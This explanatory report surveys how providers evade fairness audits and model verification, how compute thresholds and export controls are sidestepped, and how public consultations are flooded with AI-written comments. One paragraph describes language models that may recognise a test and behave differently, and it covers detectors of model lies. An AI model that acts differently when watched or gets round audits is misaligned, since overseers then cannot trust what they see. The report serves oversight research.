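Secrecy alone isn't enough, because the auditor has to allow for the mistakes that honest models make. Suppose an honest model is wrong 15% of the time and the auditor accepts error rates of up to 20%. On 1,000 queries split equally between two groups, the provider can alter at least 50 answers without exceeding that limit, which is enough to change the gap between the groups by 10 percentage points. In experiments with US census records and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that providers could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points.

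When the number of queries rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap that a provider could hide fell to zero on only one task, telling whether a celebrity was smiling. Models do this so reliably that the auditor could set a strict limit on errors. On harder tasks, a provider could still hide some of the gap however many queries the auditor sent. The method also fails if the auditor's own labels show no gap between the groups, because answers altered to look fair then match the labels at least as well as the honest answers did.

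A single auditor may not have enough cases from every group. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for several auditors to combine their results, even though some of them might secretly be working for the provider. The method reduced the resulting error by up to 78% on average, compared with having no defence. It doesn't reveal whether the provider's answers were genuine.

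### Checking a sample that the provider chose

Sometimes the provider hands over a sample of its past decisions instead of answering queries. Lafargue and colleagues studied whether a supervisor could detect when a provider had doctored such a sample. They assumed that the supervisor could obtain the full dataset, and used seven statistical tests to compare the sample with it. They measured fairness as the lower approval rate divided by the higher, with 0.8 as the pass mark.

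On three of the seven datasets, a provider submitting a tenth of its records could reach the pass mark without failing any test. In one of these, on income, the true ratio was 0.67 and the best undetected sample showed 0.95. In another, on bank fraud, the ratio rose from 0.35 to a perfect 1. That ratio compared how often the model flagged each group for fraud, not how often it approved them, and only about 1% of cases were fraudulent, so a few changes were enough to raise it that far. On the other four datasets the provider gained less, and the highest ratio it reached was 0.54.

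Larger samples limited how far the provider could raise the ratios without being detected. When it had to submit a fifth of its records, the best undetected ratios fell to 0.84 for income and 0.80 for fraud, both of which still reached the pass mark. These are worst cases, because the simulated provider knew which tests the supervisor would use and could draw many samples before choosing one. Combining tests made manipulation easier to detect, because samples designed to pass one test often failed another.

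A supervisor who has the full dataset could calculate the ratio from it. The tests are therefore most useful for establishing whether a provider misrepresented its data, which may matter for penalties. They also depend on the full dataset being genuine. Lafargue and colleagues conclude that auditors should not let the provider choose the sample.

### Proving which model answered

A provider can use cryptography to prove that its customers get the same model that was audited. It first publishes a commitment, a code that binds it to one model without revealing the model. It then proves that this model achieved a certain score on the auditor's data, using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Later it can prove to each customer that the same model produced their answer. The auditor doesn't need to trust the provider or see the model.

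The proof covers only the audit data, which is less than an auditor would want. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a provider that knows this data before it commits to a model can prepare a model specifically for it, without breaking the cryptography. In one experiment, a certified model was over 99% accurate on the audit data and less than 30% accurate on fresh data of the same kind. The researchers examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the schemes allowed audits on public datasets.

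The remedy is for the provider to commit to its model before the auditor draws fresh data. Unlike the shared candidate set, these data stay unknown to the provider until it can no longer change the model. Luck and colleagues prove that this works for accuracy. With 10,000 fresh examples, the probability that a model passes with a true error rate more than 4 percentage points above the limit is below 0.1%. Narrowing that margin to 2 points takes 40,000 examples.

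Proofs on that scale take a lot of computation for large models. *FairZK* (2025) reduced the work by proving fairness from a model's parameters and summary information about its inputs, without running it on a dataset. The proof took 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an existing system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. At that speed, 400 answers would take about 43 hours, even if each needed only one run. The paper's own method makes the commitment in milliseconds by checking selected paths through the network, but its proofs disclose some of the model's weights and internal values.

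Secure hardware is faster. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer whose contents the machine's operator cannot read or change. It can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running. In the system built for *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the provider loads its encrypted model into such an environment and the auditor loads its encrypted questions. The hardware runs the test and signs a record that links the result to digital fingerprints of the model and the questions. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint.

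Their prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors and was slow. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (units of text), about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a graphics processor without the protection. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but according to its price list, that ratio is for ordinary processors without the secure environment. Newer hardware has removed most of this disadvantage. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of Nvidia's secure mode at under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and close to zero for a 70-billion-parameter one. In 2025 the technology could protect only one graphics processor at a time, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes systems that protect several working together.

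An auditor who relies on secure hardware has to trust both its manufacturer and whoever has the machine. SecurityWeek reports that researchers built a device for under $1,000 that defeated the latest secure environments from Intel and AMD, which also let them defeat Nvidia's attestation. The attack requires physical access, so it is unlikely in most uses of secure hardware. In an audit, however, the suspected adversary is the provider, which may own the data centre. Running the test on machines that belong to someone else would reduce the risk.

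Few customers could use attestation today. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the services through which four major vendors sell access to models and found that none offered attested answers, although the chips support them.

Commitments and attestations also do not prevent a provider from choosing a flattering model in the first place. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer that trains many models and discloses only the one that looks best. An auditor who retrains that model from the same code and data gets the same result, and no one has altered an answer or edited a parameter. Requiring the developer to register its plan for training and selecting models beforehand would let an auditor with the code and data check whether it followed the plan.

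### From classifiers to general-purpose models

Most of these results concern small models that give one fixed answer to each question, but some of the reasoning also applies to chatbots. If an auditor asks a language model whether to interview each of 400 job applicants and records only yes or no, the minimum number of answers a provider must alter is calculated the same way. Godinot and colleagues argue that their approach extends to any measure for which one can put an upper limit on the effect of a single altered answer. They have not tested it on a model that writes text; their Twitter experiment used a classifier.

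Verification queries are harder to use, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Suppose an honest model gives a different answer from before 10% of the time. An auditor who treated any mismatch as proof of manipulation would wrongly accuse the provider in 41% of audits with 5 verification queries. To avoid this, the auditor would have to ask each question many times and compare how often each answer appears, which costs more and may make the queries easier to recognise.

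The model can also change between the two sets of answers. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes a fairness audit of language models that lasted 13 months and made 248,400 calls to the providers' services. In that time the providers retired two of the models, removed another and changed a fourth without changing its name. The bias persisted in the models that replaced them, but no one could still check the evidence about the original models. A mismatch might therefore result from fairwashing or just an update, and a provider accused of fairwashing can plausibly say that it only updated the model.

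Auditors can try to identify a model from its answers. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows, where different models tend to make different mistakes. It detected all 155 substitutions in a test on 16 commercial services and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The method compares a reseller's service with the developer's official one, so it can catch a reseller that swaps in a cheaper model. When the developer is under audit, the auditor has no independent version for comparison. This kind of identification can also be fooled. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites research in which a weaker model passed as a stronger one after extra training.

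An auditor who can see inside the model has a better chance of detecting altered answers. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to tell whether a provider had returned a model's real response to a query or its response to a different one. They scored the detectors on a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect). Given only yes-or-no answers, the detectors scored about 0.5 however much data and computing power they had. Access to the model's internal calculations raised the average score to roughly 0.7. The models tested were again small classifiers, and the detectors had no verification queries. An auditor with neither known answers nor internal access can therefore do little better than guess.

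All of the methods so far are designed to detect a provider that changes the answers. A language model might instead recognise the test and change its own behaviour, as Volkswagen's software did. Proving that auditors and customers get the same model would not reveal this. Goyal and colleagues tested whether detectors could identify lies from the internal activity of four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The average score was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training, where the instructions told the model to deceive. It fell to 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject, and in some cases the detectors did no better than guessing. More training examples often made the detectors worse at identifying these other lies, probably because they learned features specific to one kind. An auditor would need examples of the kind of deception it was looking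 for, and is unlikely to have them for a model that has not yet been caught.

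## How do companies and traders stay outside a rule's reach?

A company does not need to alter its answers to an auditor if the law requiring the audit does not apply to it. Most AI rules apply only to certain kinds of tools, to models above a certain size, or within a certain territory. Incident-reporting laws apply only to events that fit their definitions. The company is usually the first to judge whether a rule covers it, and often nobody checks. Some companies fall outside a rule because legislators never meant to include them, while others have restructured their business to avoid it or lied about what they do. Outsiders can have trouble telling these cases apart.

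### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it every year for bias by race and sex. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, the law was the first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

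New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if employers use it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city's rules limit this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose two employers score applicants with the same software. The first gives the score 40% of the weight and interviews and experience 30% each, so it needs an audit. The second gives interviews 40% and the score 30%, so it doesn't, even though the software and any bias in it are the same. Applicants can't see the weights, and an employer may never have written them down.

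In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of them companies that had hired the university's graduates. They searched as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

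The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer without a visible audit might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have decided that its tool was not covered, or kept a bad result to itself. It might have told applicants by email, or posted the audit where the students didn't find it. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

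Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One other company said it used automated tools elsewhere but chose not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is avoidance in a sense, but it is lawful, and it means that unaudited tools are not used on the city's applicants.

The published results looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 ratios between groups' selection or scoring rates were below the 0.8 rule of thumb, but in a companion study, auditors told interviewers that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to publish it. Employers have a financial incentive to withhold bad results, since fines reach at most $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year, while publishing a bad result could support a much more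 expensive discrimination case. The auditors' accounts are reasonable evidence that some employers broke the law, but they don't show how many, and they provide little information about employers that never commissioned an audit.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 up to June 2025 "ineffective". When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the responsible department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The Comptroller's staff also found at least 17 potential problems at 32 companies where the department, after reviewing their published audits, had found only one.

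A more basic weakness was that all 32 companies came from lists, compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. These employers had already accepted that the law covered them, so even a perfect review could not have caught an employer that wrongly decided it was exempt.

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and ask for demonstrations of hiring tools. It declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about, or to research why it received so few complaints. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but such evidence would be hard to find because applicants rarely know how an employer used their scores. *Null Compliance* had reported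 that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm sells bias audits, say the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rarely used. The promised improvements concern complaints and reviews, and employers still decide whether the definition covers them.

### Training-compute thresholds

Numerical thresholds leave less room for interpretation. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). The model's provider must then evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold for "frontier" models ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and imposes its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue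 above $500 million.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) note that training compute is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. For language models, the usual approximation is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to improve it. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes

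6 × (1 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

This is 10% below the EU threshold and less than a tenth of California's. Training the model on another 1.7 trillion tokens would put it over the EU threshold.

The developer could instead start from its hardware, since the Commission accepts either method. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each completing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need 26 days for this training run. But that speed is an estimate. If the chips averaged 4.5 × 10¹⁴ instead, the same 26 days would come to about 1.01 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. A developer this close to the threshold could reach either answer honestly, or pick the method that gave the answer it wanted.

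The total also depends on which computation counts. Guidance from the European Commission covers data that another AI model has generated, known as synthetic data:

| Computation | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| The main training run | Yes |
| Further training by the same provider | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
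| Training the model that generated the data | No |
| Answering users' questions after release | No |

Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters wrote 1.5 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the example. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating this text adds 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁵, and the new model exceeds the threshold if its developer kept the synthetic text private.

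The computation used to train the larger model would not count, even if it came to 10²⁶ operations. This weakens the threshold because developers can train a small model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. The small model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with far less computation than learning the same things from scratch would take. Two models with the same official total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

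Computation at run time causes a similar problem. A model often does better on hard questions if it writes out a long chain of reasoning first. If the 100-billion-parameter model writes 50,000 tokens before answering instead of 500, it uses a hundred times as much computation, but its training total stays at 9 × 10²⁴. Training a model to reason well does count toward that total, though it may take far less computation than the main run. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed distillation, reinforcement learning and more efficient training as developments that undermine compute thresholds.

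When a company modifies another company's model, the Commission normally treats it as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modification can therefore use up to 10²⁵ operations, as many as a new model can use before it reaches the systemic-risk threshold. The Commission says that few modifications are this large at present and that it may change the rule. California's law counts the computation a developer uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to an earlier model.

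When the original provider changes a model, the Commission treats every version from the same large training run as one model, so the provider can't reset the count by renaming it. But models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the extra time can also apply to new releases built on them. The Commission acknowledges that telling whether a release is a new model may require technical details that the provider hasn't published.

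Most of the political pressure has been to raise the EU threshold. France and Germany wanted this to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold without amending the Act. By April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*).

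The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026 to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, but the duties on general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

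A higher threshold would give regulators fewer models to examine, but it would not address distillation, and more of the capable small models would fall below it.

There is still a good case for keeping compute thresholds in some form. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but a developer can estimate it before a large training run begins, so its duties can start before there is a model to test. Compute is also harder to fake than a test score. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, but a training run on thousands of chips leaves bills, electricity records and logs. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Used alongside this power, the threshold mainly determines which models regulators look at first. How well this works for distilled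 models depends on whether the Commission uses the power.

### AI chips and national borders

The United States restricts where the most advanced computing chips can go, and exporters need a licence from the Commerce Department to send them to China. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what it contains, where it is going and who will use it, so smugglers usually lie about at least one of these.

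Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping documents to disguise the goods and the recipients, and the chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Hsu's sentencing was set for February 2026. He faced up to 10 years in prison, and his company faced a fine of up to twice its gross gain.

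The same investigation led to charges against two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reports. Prosecutors say that Gong's associates bought chips through intermediaries who falsely claimed the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries that don't require a licence. They say that workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and that the paperwork described the chips as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly agreed to have inspectors not say that the goods were going to China, and discussed what story to tell after US authorities detained a shipment. Gong faces up to 10 years in prison if convicted of conspiring to smuggle goods, and Yuan up to 20 if convicted of conspiring to violate export-control law.

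Another alleged scheme relied on shipping chips through other countries. In November 2025, federal authorities arrested four men accused of sending hundreds of Nvidia chips from Alabama to China through Malaysia and Thailand (Gerut, 2025, *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*). The charges were conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering, according to CyberScoop.

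Governments can also change what a rule covers. On the day the Justice Department announced the Hsu case, the US government moved to allow exports to China of the same model as many of the smuggled chips. This weakens the argument, which prosecutors emphasised in their announcement, that the sales gravely threatened national security. The earlier shipments were still illegal, because Hsu had exported the chips without the required licence.

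Large, established companies have broken the export rules too, though the two biggest recent cases did not involve AI chips. In February 2026 the Commerce Department announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, which makes machinery for chip factories, for illegally shipping $126 million of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay $95 million and made admissions in a plea agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that penalties and forfeitures for smuggling chip technology to China totaled nearly $420 million in 12 months, and that the flow had not stopped. Penalties are a poor measure of that flow because they cover only the shipments investigators discovered.

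Governments can make a company's location matter less by attaching duties to the market it sells in. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is headquartered, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Act also covers a developer's use of its own unreleased model if the model is essential to a service the developer sells in the EU or affects the rights of people there. But it exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research and development. A developer could therefore have a very capable model in its laboratory that the Act does not yet cover, without misleading anyone.

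### Telling evasion from non-coverage

Concealment is usually the best evidence of evasion. An exporter with a real customer in Malaysia has no reason to relabel the chips, and could show an inspector the chips running in the customer's data centre. Hsu would not have needed false paperwork for lawful shipments. Evasion is harder to show when a company merely publishes nothing, as most of the New York employers did, because an employer the law doesn't cover has nothing to publish either.

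Investigators then need records of what the company did. For a hiring tool, they could compare applicants' scores with the employer's decisions. Suppose 1,000 people applied, the employer interviewed 100, and 97 of those were among the 100 highest scorers. That would cast doubt on an employer's claim that it gave the score little weight. The claim might still be true if the employer's other criteria happened to favour the same people, so investigators would also want to see how it treated applicants with high scores but weak qualifications otherwise, and those with low scores but strong qualifications.

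For an AI model, the equivalent records are training logs, chip use and the sources of synthetic data. They can show whether a developer correctly reported its total training operations, but not whether it stopped at 9 × 10²⁴ because it ran out of money or because it wanted to avoid the EU's duties. A developer that left out private synthetic data it should have counted would have reported a false total, whatever its reason for stopping.

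In the EU, who has to produce this evidence depends on whether the model is above the threshold. If it is, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and must make the argument if it thinks its model is not a systemic risk. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so a weak argument does not delay them. Below the threshold, the Commission has to establish that a model is advanced enough to designate. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to models that may qualify.

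Export law also requires the company to apply for a licence before it ships. But to convict someone of smuggling, prosecutors must prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, which is one reason a guilty plea such as Hsu's is much stronger evidence than a charge.

In New York City, an employer that considers itself exempt from the rule on hiring software doesn't have to tell anyone or give a reason. Almost the whole burden of questioning the exemption falls on the city and on job seekers, who know the least about how employers use their software. The city could instead require every employer that scores applicants with software to file a short statement of how much weight it gives the scores. Some employers would lie, but the city would then have a specific claim to check against their records.

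## How are public consultations and agencies flooded?

Companies and campaigners can also try to change a rule before it takes effect. American agencies normally publish a proposed regulation and invite the public to comment. Officials can learn things they don't know from the comments, such as what it costs to replace a furnace in an old house, and see how strongly people feel. In California, any interested person may send a state agency written arguments about a proposed regulation, according to *SB 1159* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on AI and public participation. The agency does not have to do what most commenters want.

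Flooding can send an agency more messages than its staff can read. At two minutes each, 20,000 messages would keep one employee busy for about 17 weeks. Flooding can also hide who is speaking, because an agency often has only a name and an email address to go on and can't tell a thousand residents from one campaigner using a thousand names. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote the Californian bill, points out in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* that giving an opinion used to take some effort, which helped officials judge what mattered to people. If AI removes that effort, a large number of comments is weaker evidence of public feeling.

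### The net neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed changing its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. It received a record 22 million comments. An investigation by the New York Attorney General's Office found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to the California Assembly Committee on Elections' *AB 1736* (2026).

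Contractors working for the broadband industry submitted more than 8.5 million comments, using people's identities without their knowledge or consent. A 19-year-old college student used software to make up names and addresses for another 7.7 million, and an unknown party filed 1.6 million under fictitious identities. The investigators found no direct evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but said the campaign's organisers had largely ignored clear warning signs. In 2021, three of the marketing companies involved agreed to pay more than $4 million in penalties.

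Most of this did not require AI that could write well. The contractors needed real people's details, and the student's software only had to invent names. Officials could easily recognise older campaigns that sent thousands of copies of the same letter, and language models remove that weakness. In 2019 a Harvard undergraduate tested this by submitting 1,001 machine-written comments to a government consultation on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, according to Schneier on Security's *AI and Political Lobbying*.

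### Southern California's gas appliance rules

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its staff proposed two rules to shift sales of furnaces and water heaters from gas to electricity. Zero-emission models would have had to make up 30% of each manufacturer's sales in 2027, rising to 90% in 2036. Customers could still have bought gas appliances, but manufacturers would have paid a fee on each one, from $50 for a water heater within the target to $500 for a furnace beyond it. The district estimated that the rules would eventually cut NOx emissions by six tons a day and prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

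Before the vote, the board received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, compared with the handful of comments that items on its agenda usually attract. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertised itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. On 6 June 2025, the board rejected the proposed rules by 7 votes to 5.

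The district's staff noticed some odd messages. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had drafted. Several came from a single CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, as Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. Staff then wrote to 172 of the people named on the messages. Of the five who answered, two confirmed that they had sent a message, and three said they knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

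The district rightly concluded that five replies, three of them denials, were too few to judge the whole batch. Anywhere from 3 (under 2%) to 170 (99%) of the 172 messages could have been false, depending on how many of the people who didn't reply had sent genuine messages. People who were angry that someone had used their name may also have been more likely to reply. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, a 95% confidence interval for the share of false messages would run from about 15% to 95%. Still, the three denials suggest that someone sent messages without consent, which was reason enough to investigate further.

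Klink said the campaign was part of a larger effort to tell residents about the rules' costs and "make it easy for them to voice their concerns". He did not say who had paid for it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, which means about one message arrived for every 25 people contacted. He later denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers AI tools that personalise messages. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, doubts his denial.

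If 20,000 residents read a prepared letter and chose to send it, the campaign was ordinary lobbying, even if a language model wrote every word. It was an attack only if CiviClick or anyone else, with or without AI, sent messages in the names of people who hadn't agreed. Klink said that the company guaranteed its results. A guaranteed number of messages gives a contractor a reason to pad the total, but that doesn't show that CiviClick did so.

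Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign*. Takemura reported that no formal investigation had begun by about March 2026.

### Did the messages decide the vote?

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference", but a consultant benefits from a reputation for winning. Some board members mentioned worried citizens when explaining their votes. One who voted no said that some constituents were "ready to run him out of town", according to Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026).

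The board had other reasons to vote no. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reports that on the day of the vote, Bill Essayli, the top federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, warned the district that he would sue if it passed "illegal bans or penalties on gas appliances". A coalition that included Southern California Gas had persuaded officials from dozens of cities to oppose the rules. More than 200 people spoke at the meeting, on both sides. Janet Nguyen, who voted no, objected that the rules would raise the price of household appliances, and the mayor of Riverside worried about residents already struggling financially.

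After rejecting the rules, the board voted 7 to 4 to consider less strict ones. Members may have voted this way because they were concerned about cost, or because the emails they received had alarmed them and they wanted a compromise. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the proposal, reports in *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards* that opponents had also weakened it several months earlier.

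For the rules to pass, at least two of the seven members who voted no would have had to vote yes. Showing that the emails were decisive would require evidence of how those members intended to vote before the emails arrived, and of whether they or their staff took the emails as a sign of local opinion. The public evidence isn't enough to show this. The emails probably added to the pressure on the board, but the rules could well have failed without them.

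### Similar complaints elsewhere

In the San Francisco Bay Area, the Common Sense Coalition used another advocacy platform, Speak4, to send emails against air-quality rules. At least 10 people named on the emails told the San Francisco Chronicle they had not agreed to send them. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but the coalition says its campaign did not use any, according to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the company had given the group $150,000. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying rules that would eventually phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes.

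An official inquiry has gone further in New Mexico. While the state's environment department was considering an air-quality permit for a data centre called Project Jupiter, people reported fraudulent comments supporting the centre. One Albuquerque resident wrote that someone had submitted supportive comments under her name without her knowledge. In October 2026, the state's attorney general told the department that a "substantial share" of the comments raised concerns (Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*).

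### Sincere claims in large numbers

Honest requests can also overwhelm an agency. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) defines "agentic flooding" as an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that substantially strains a public service. The definition includes surges caused by ordinary chatbots as well as by agents that can fill in and submit forms. It also covers honest requests, so agentic flooding is often not an attack.

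Britain is the best-known example. A Computer Weekly columnist estimated that an AI agent could have written and submitted an appeal against a council tax band, which determines a household's local tax, with one click and for about 12p. A service called Objector scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes the letters. The Kent couple who designed it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours fighting a planning application near their home. The Economist's *How AI is breaking the British state* warns that complaints and demands made with such tools will overwhelm bureaucracies.

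Schmitz and colleagues are more cautious about what has happened so far. From 2,288 candidate cases in government services across 12 countries, they kept 84 in which demand had changed, AI could plausibly have caused the change, and officials or another credible source blamed AI. In 87% of these cases, people used language models to write text with little effort and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complicated in 90% of cases and more numerous in 60%. Some submissions to German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, ran to more than 4,000 pages.

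The study can't show how much AI contributed to these surges. Some of them began before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and officials may notice AI-written letters more readily than other changes in demand. Schmitz and colleagues call the effects so far moderate. They expect the greatest near-term risk in services such as courts and tax offices, where a successful claim is worth money and complicated paperwork has kept many people from applying.

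Most of the people in these cases seemed to be acting in good faith. If someone is entitled to a benefit and uses AI to claim it, the procedure is working as designed, even if the office's budget assumed that many people would give up. But a few cases involved organised campaigns, including mass challenges to voters' registrations, and in Brazil some people sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Officials cannot distinguish honest claimants from attackers by the number of submissions. They need evidence of false identities, fabricated documents or a plan to stop the agency from working.

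Who bears the burden also varies. The civic technology group mySociety, in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026), distinguishes requests that mainly benefit the person making them from those that also help the public, such as pothole reports. In planning disputes, one person succeeds when another fails, so making it easier to object puts pressure on neighbours and builders as well as on planning staff.

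### Remedies and their cost to genuine participants

Some public bodies have responded by making submissions harder. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who hears appeals over refused requests for information, stopped accepting appeals by email in April 2026 and now requires a web form or post. Staff hoped the form would make appeals shorter and easier to read, because they risked missing something in very long ones. But one employee worried about accessibility, and another pointed out that people could still paste AI text into the form, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). Each appeal already cost €50, and the office said it had no evidence of automated appeals.

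Fees and limits on submissions are quick to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues expect them to work in most cases. But these measures deter poorer people and those who struggle with computers more than they deter a well-funded campaign. Fees for benefit applications are also illegal in many places.

Identity checks address false names more directly. New Mexico's environment department changed its comment portal after the fraud reports, according to KSFR's *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026), and the Southern Californian district is considering requiring human verification for every submission. A light check might ask for a postcode or send a confirmation link. This would take residents little effort, but a campaign with a good database knows their postcodes and could supply email addresses that it controls. Checking government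 identity documents would be much harder to defeat, but it would exclude people without documents and discourage anyone with a reason to stay anonymous, such as a worker commenting on an employer's pollution permit. California's open-meetings law lets people comment to local bodies under an alias for this kind of reason. Identity checks reduce the number of sincere submissions that staff must read only by discouraging people from commenting.

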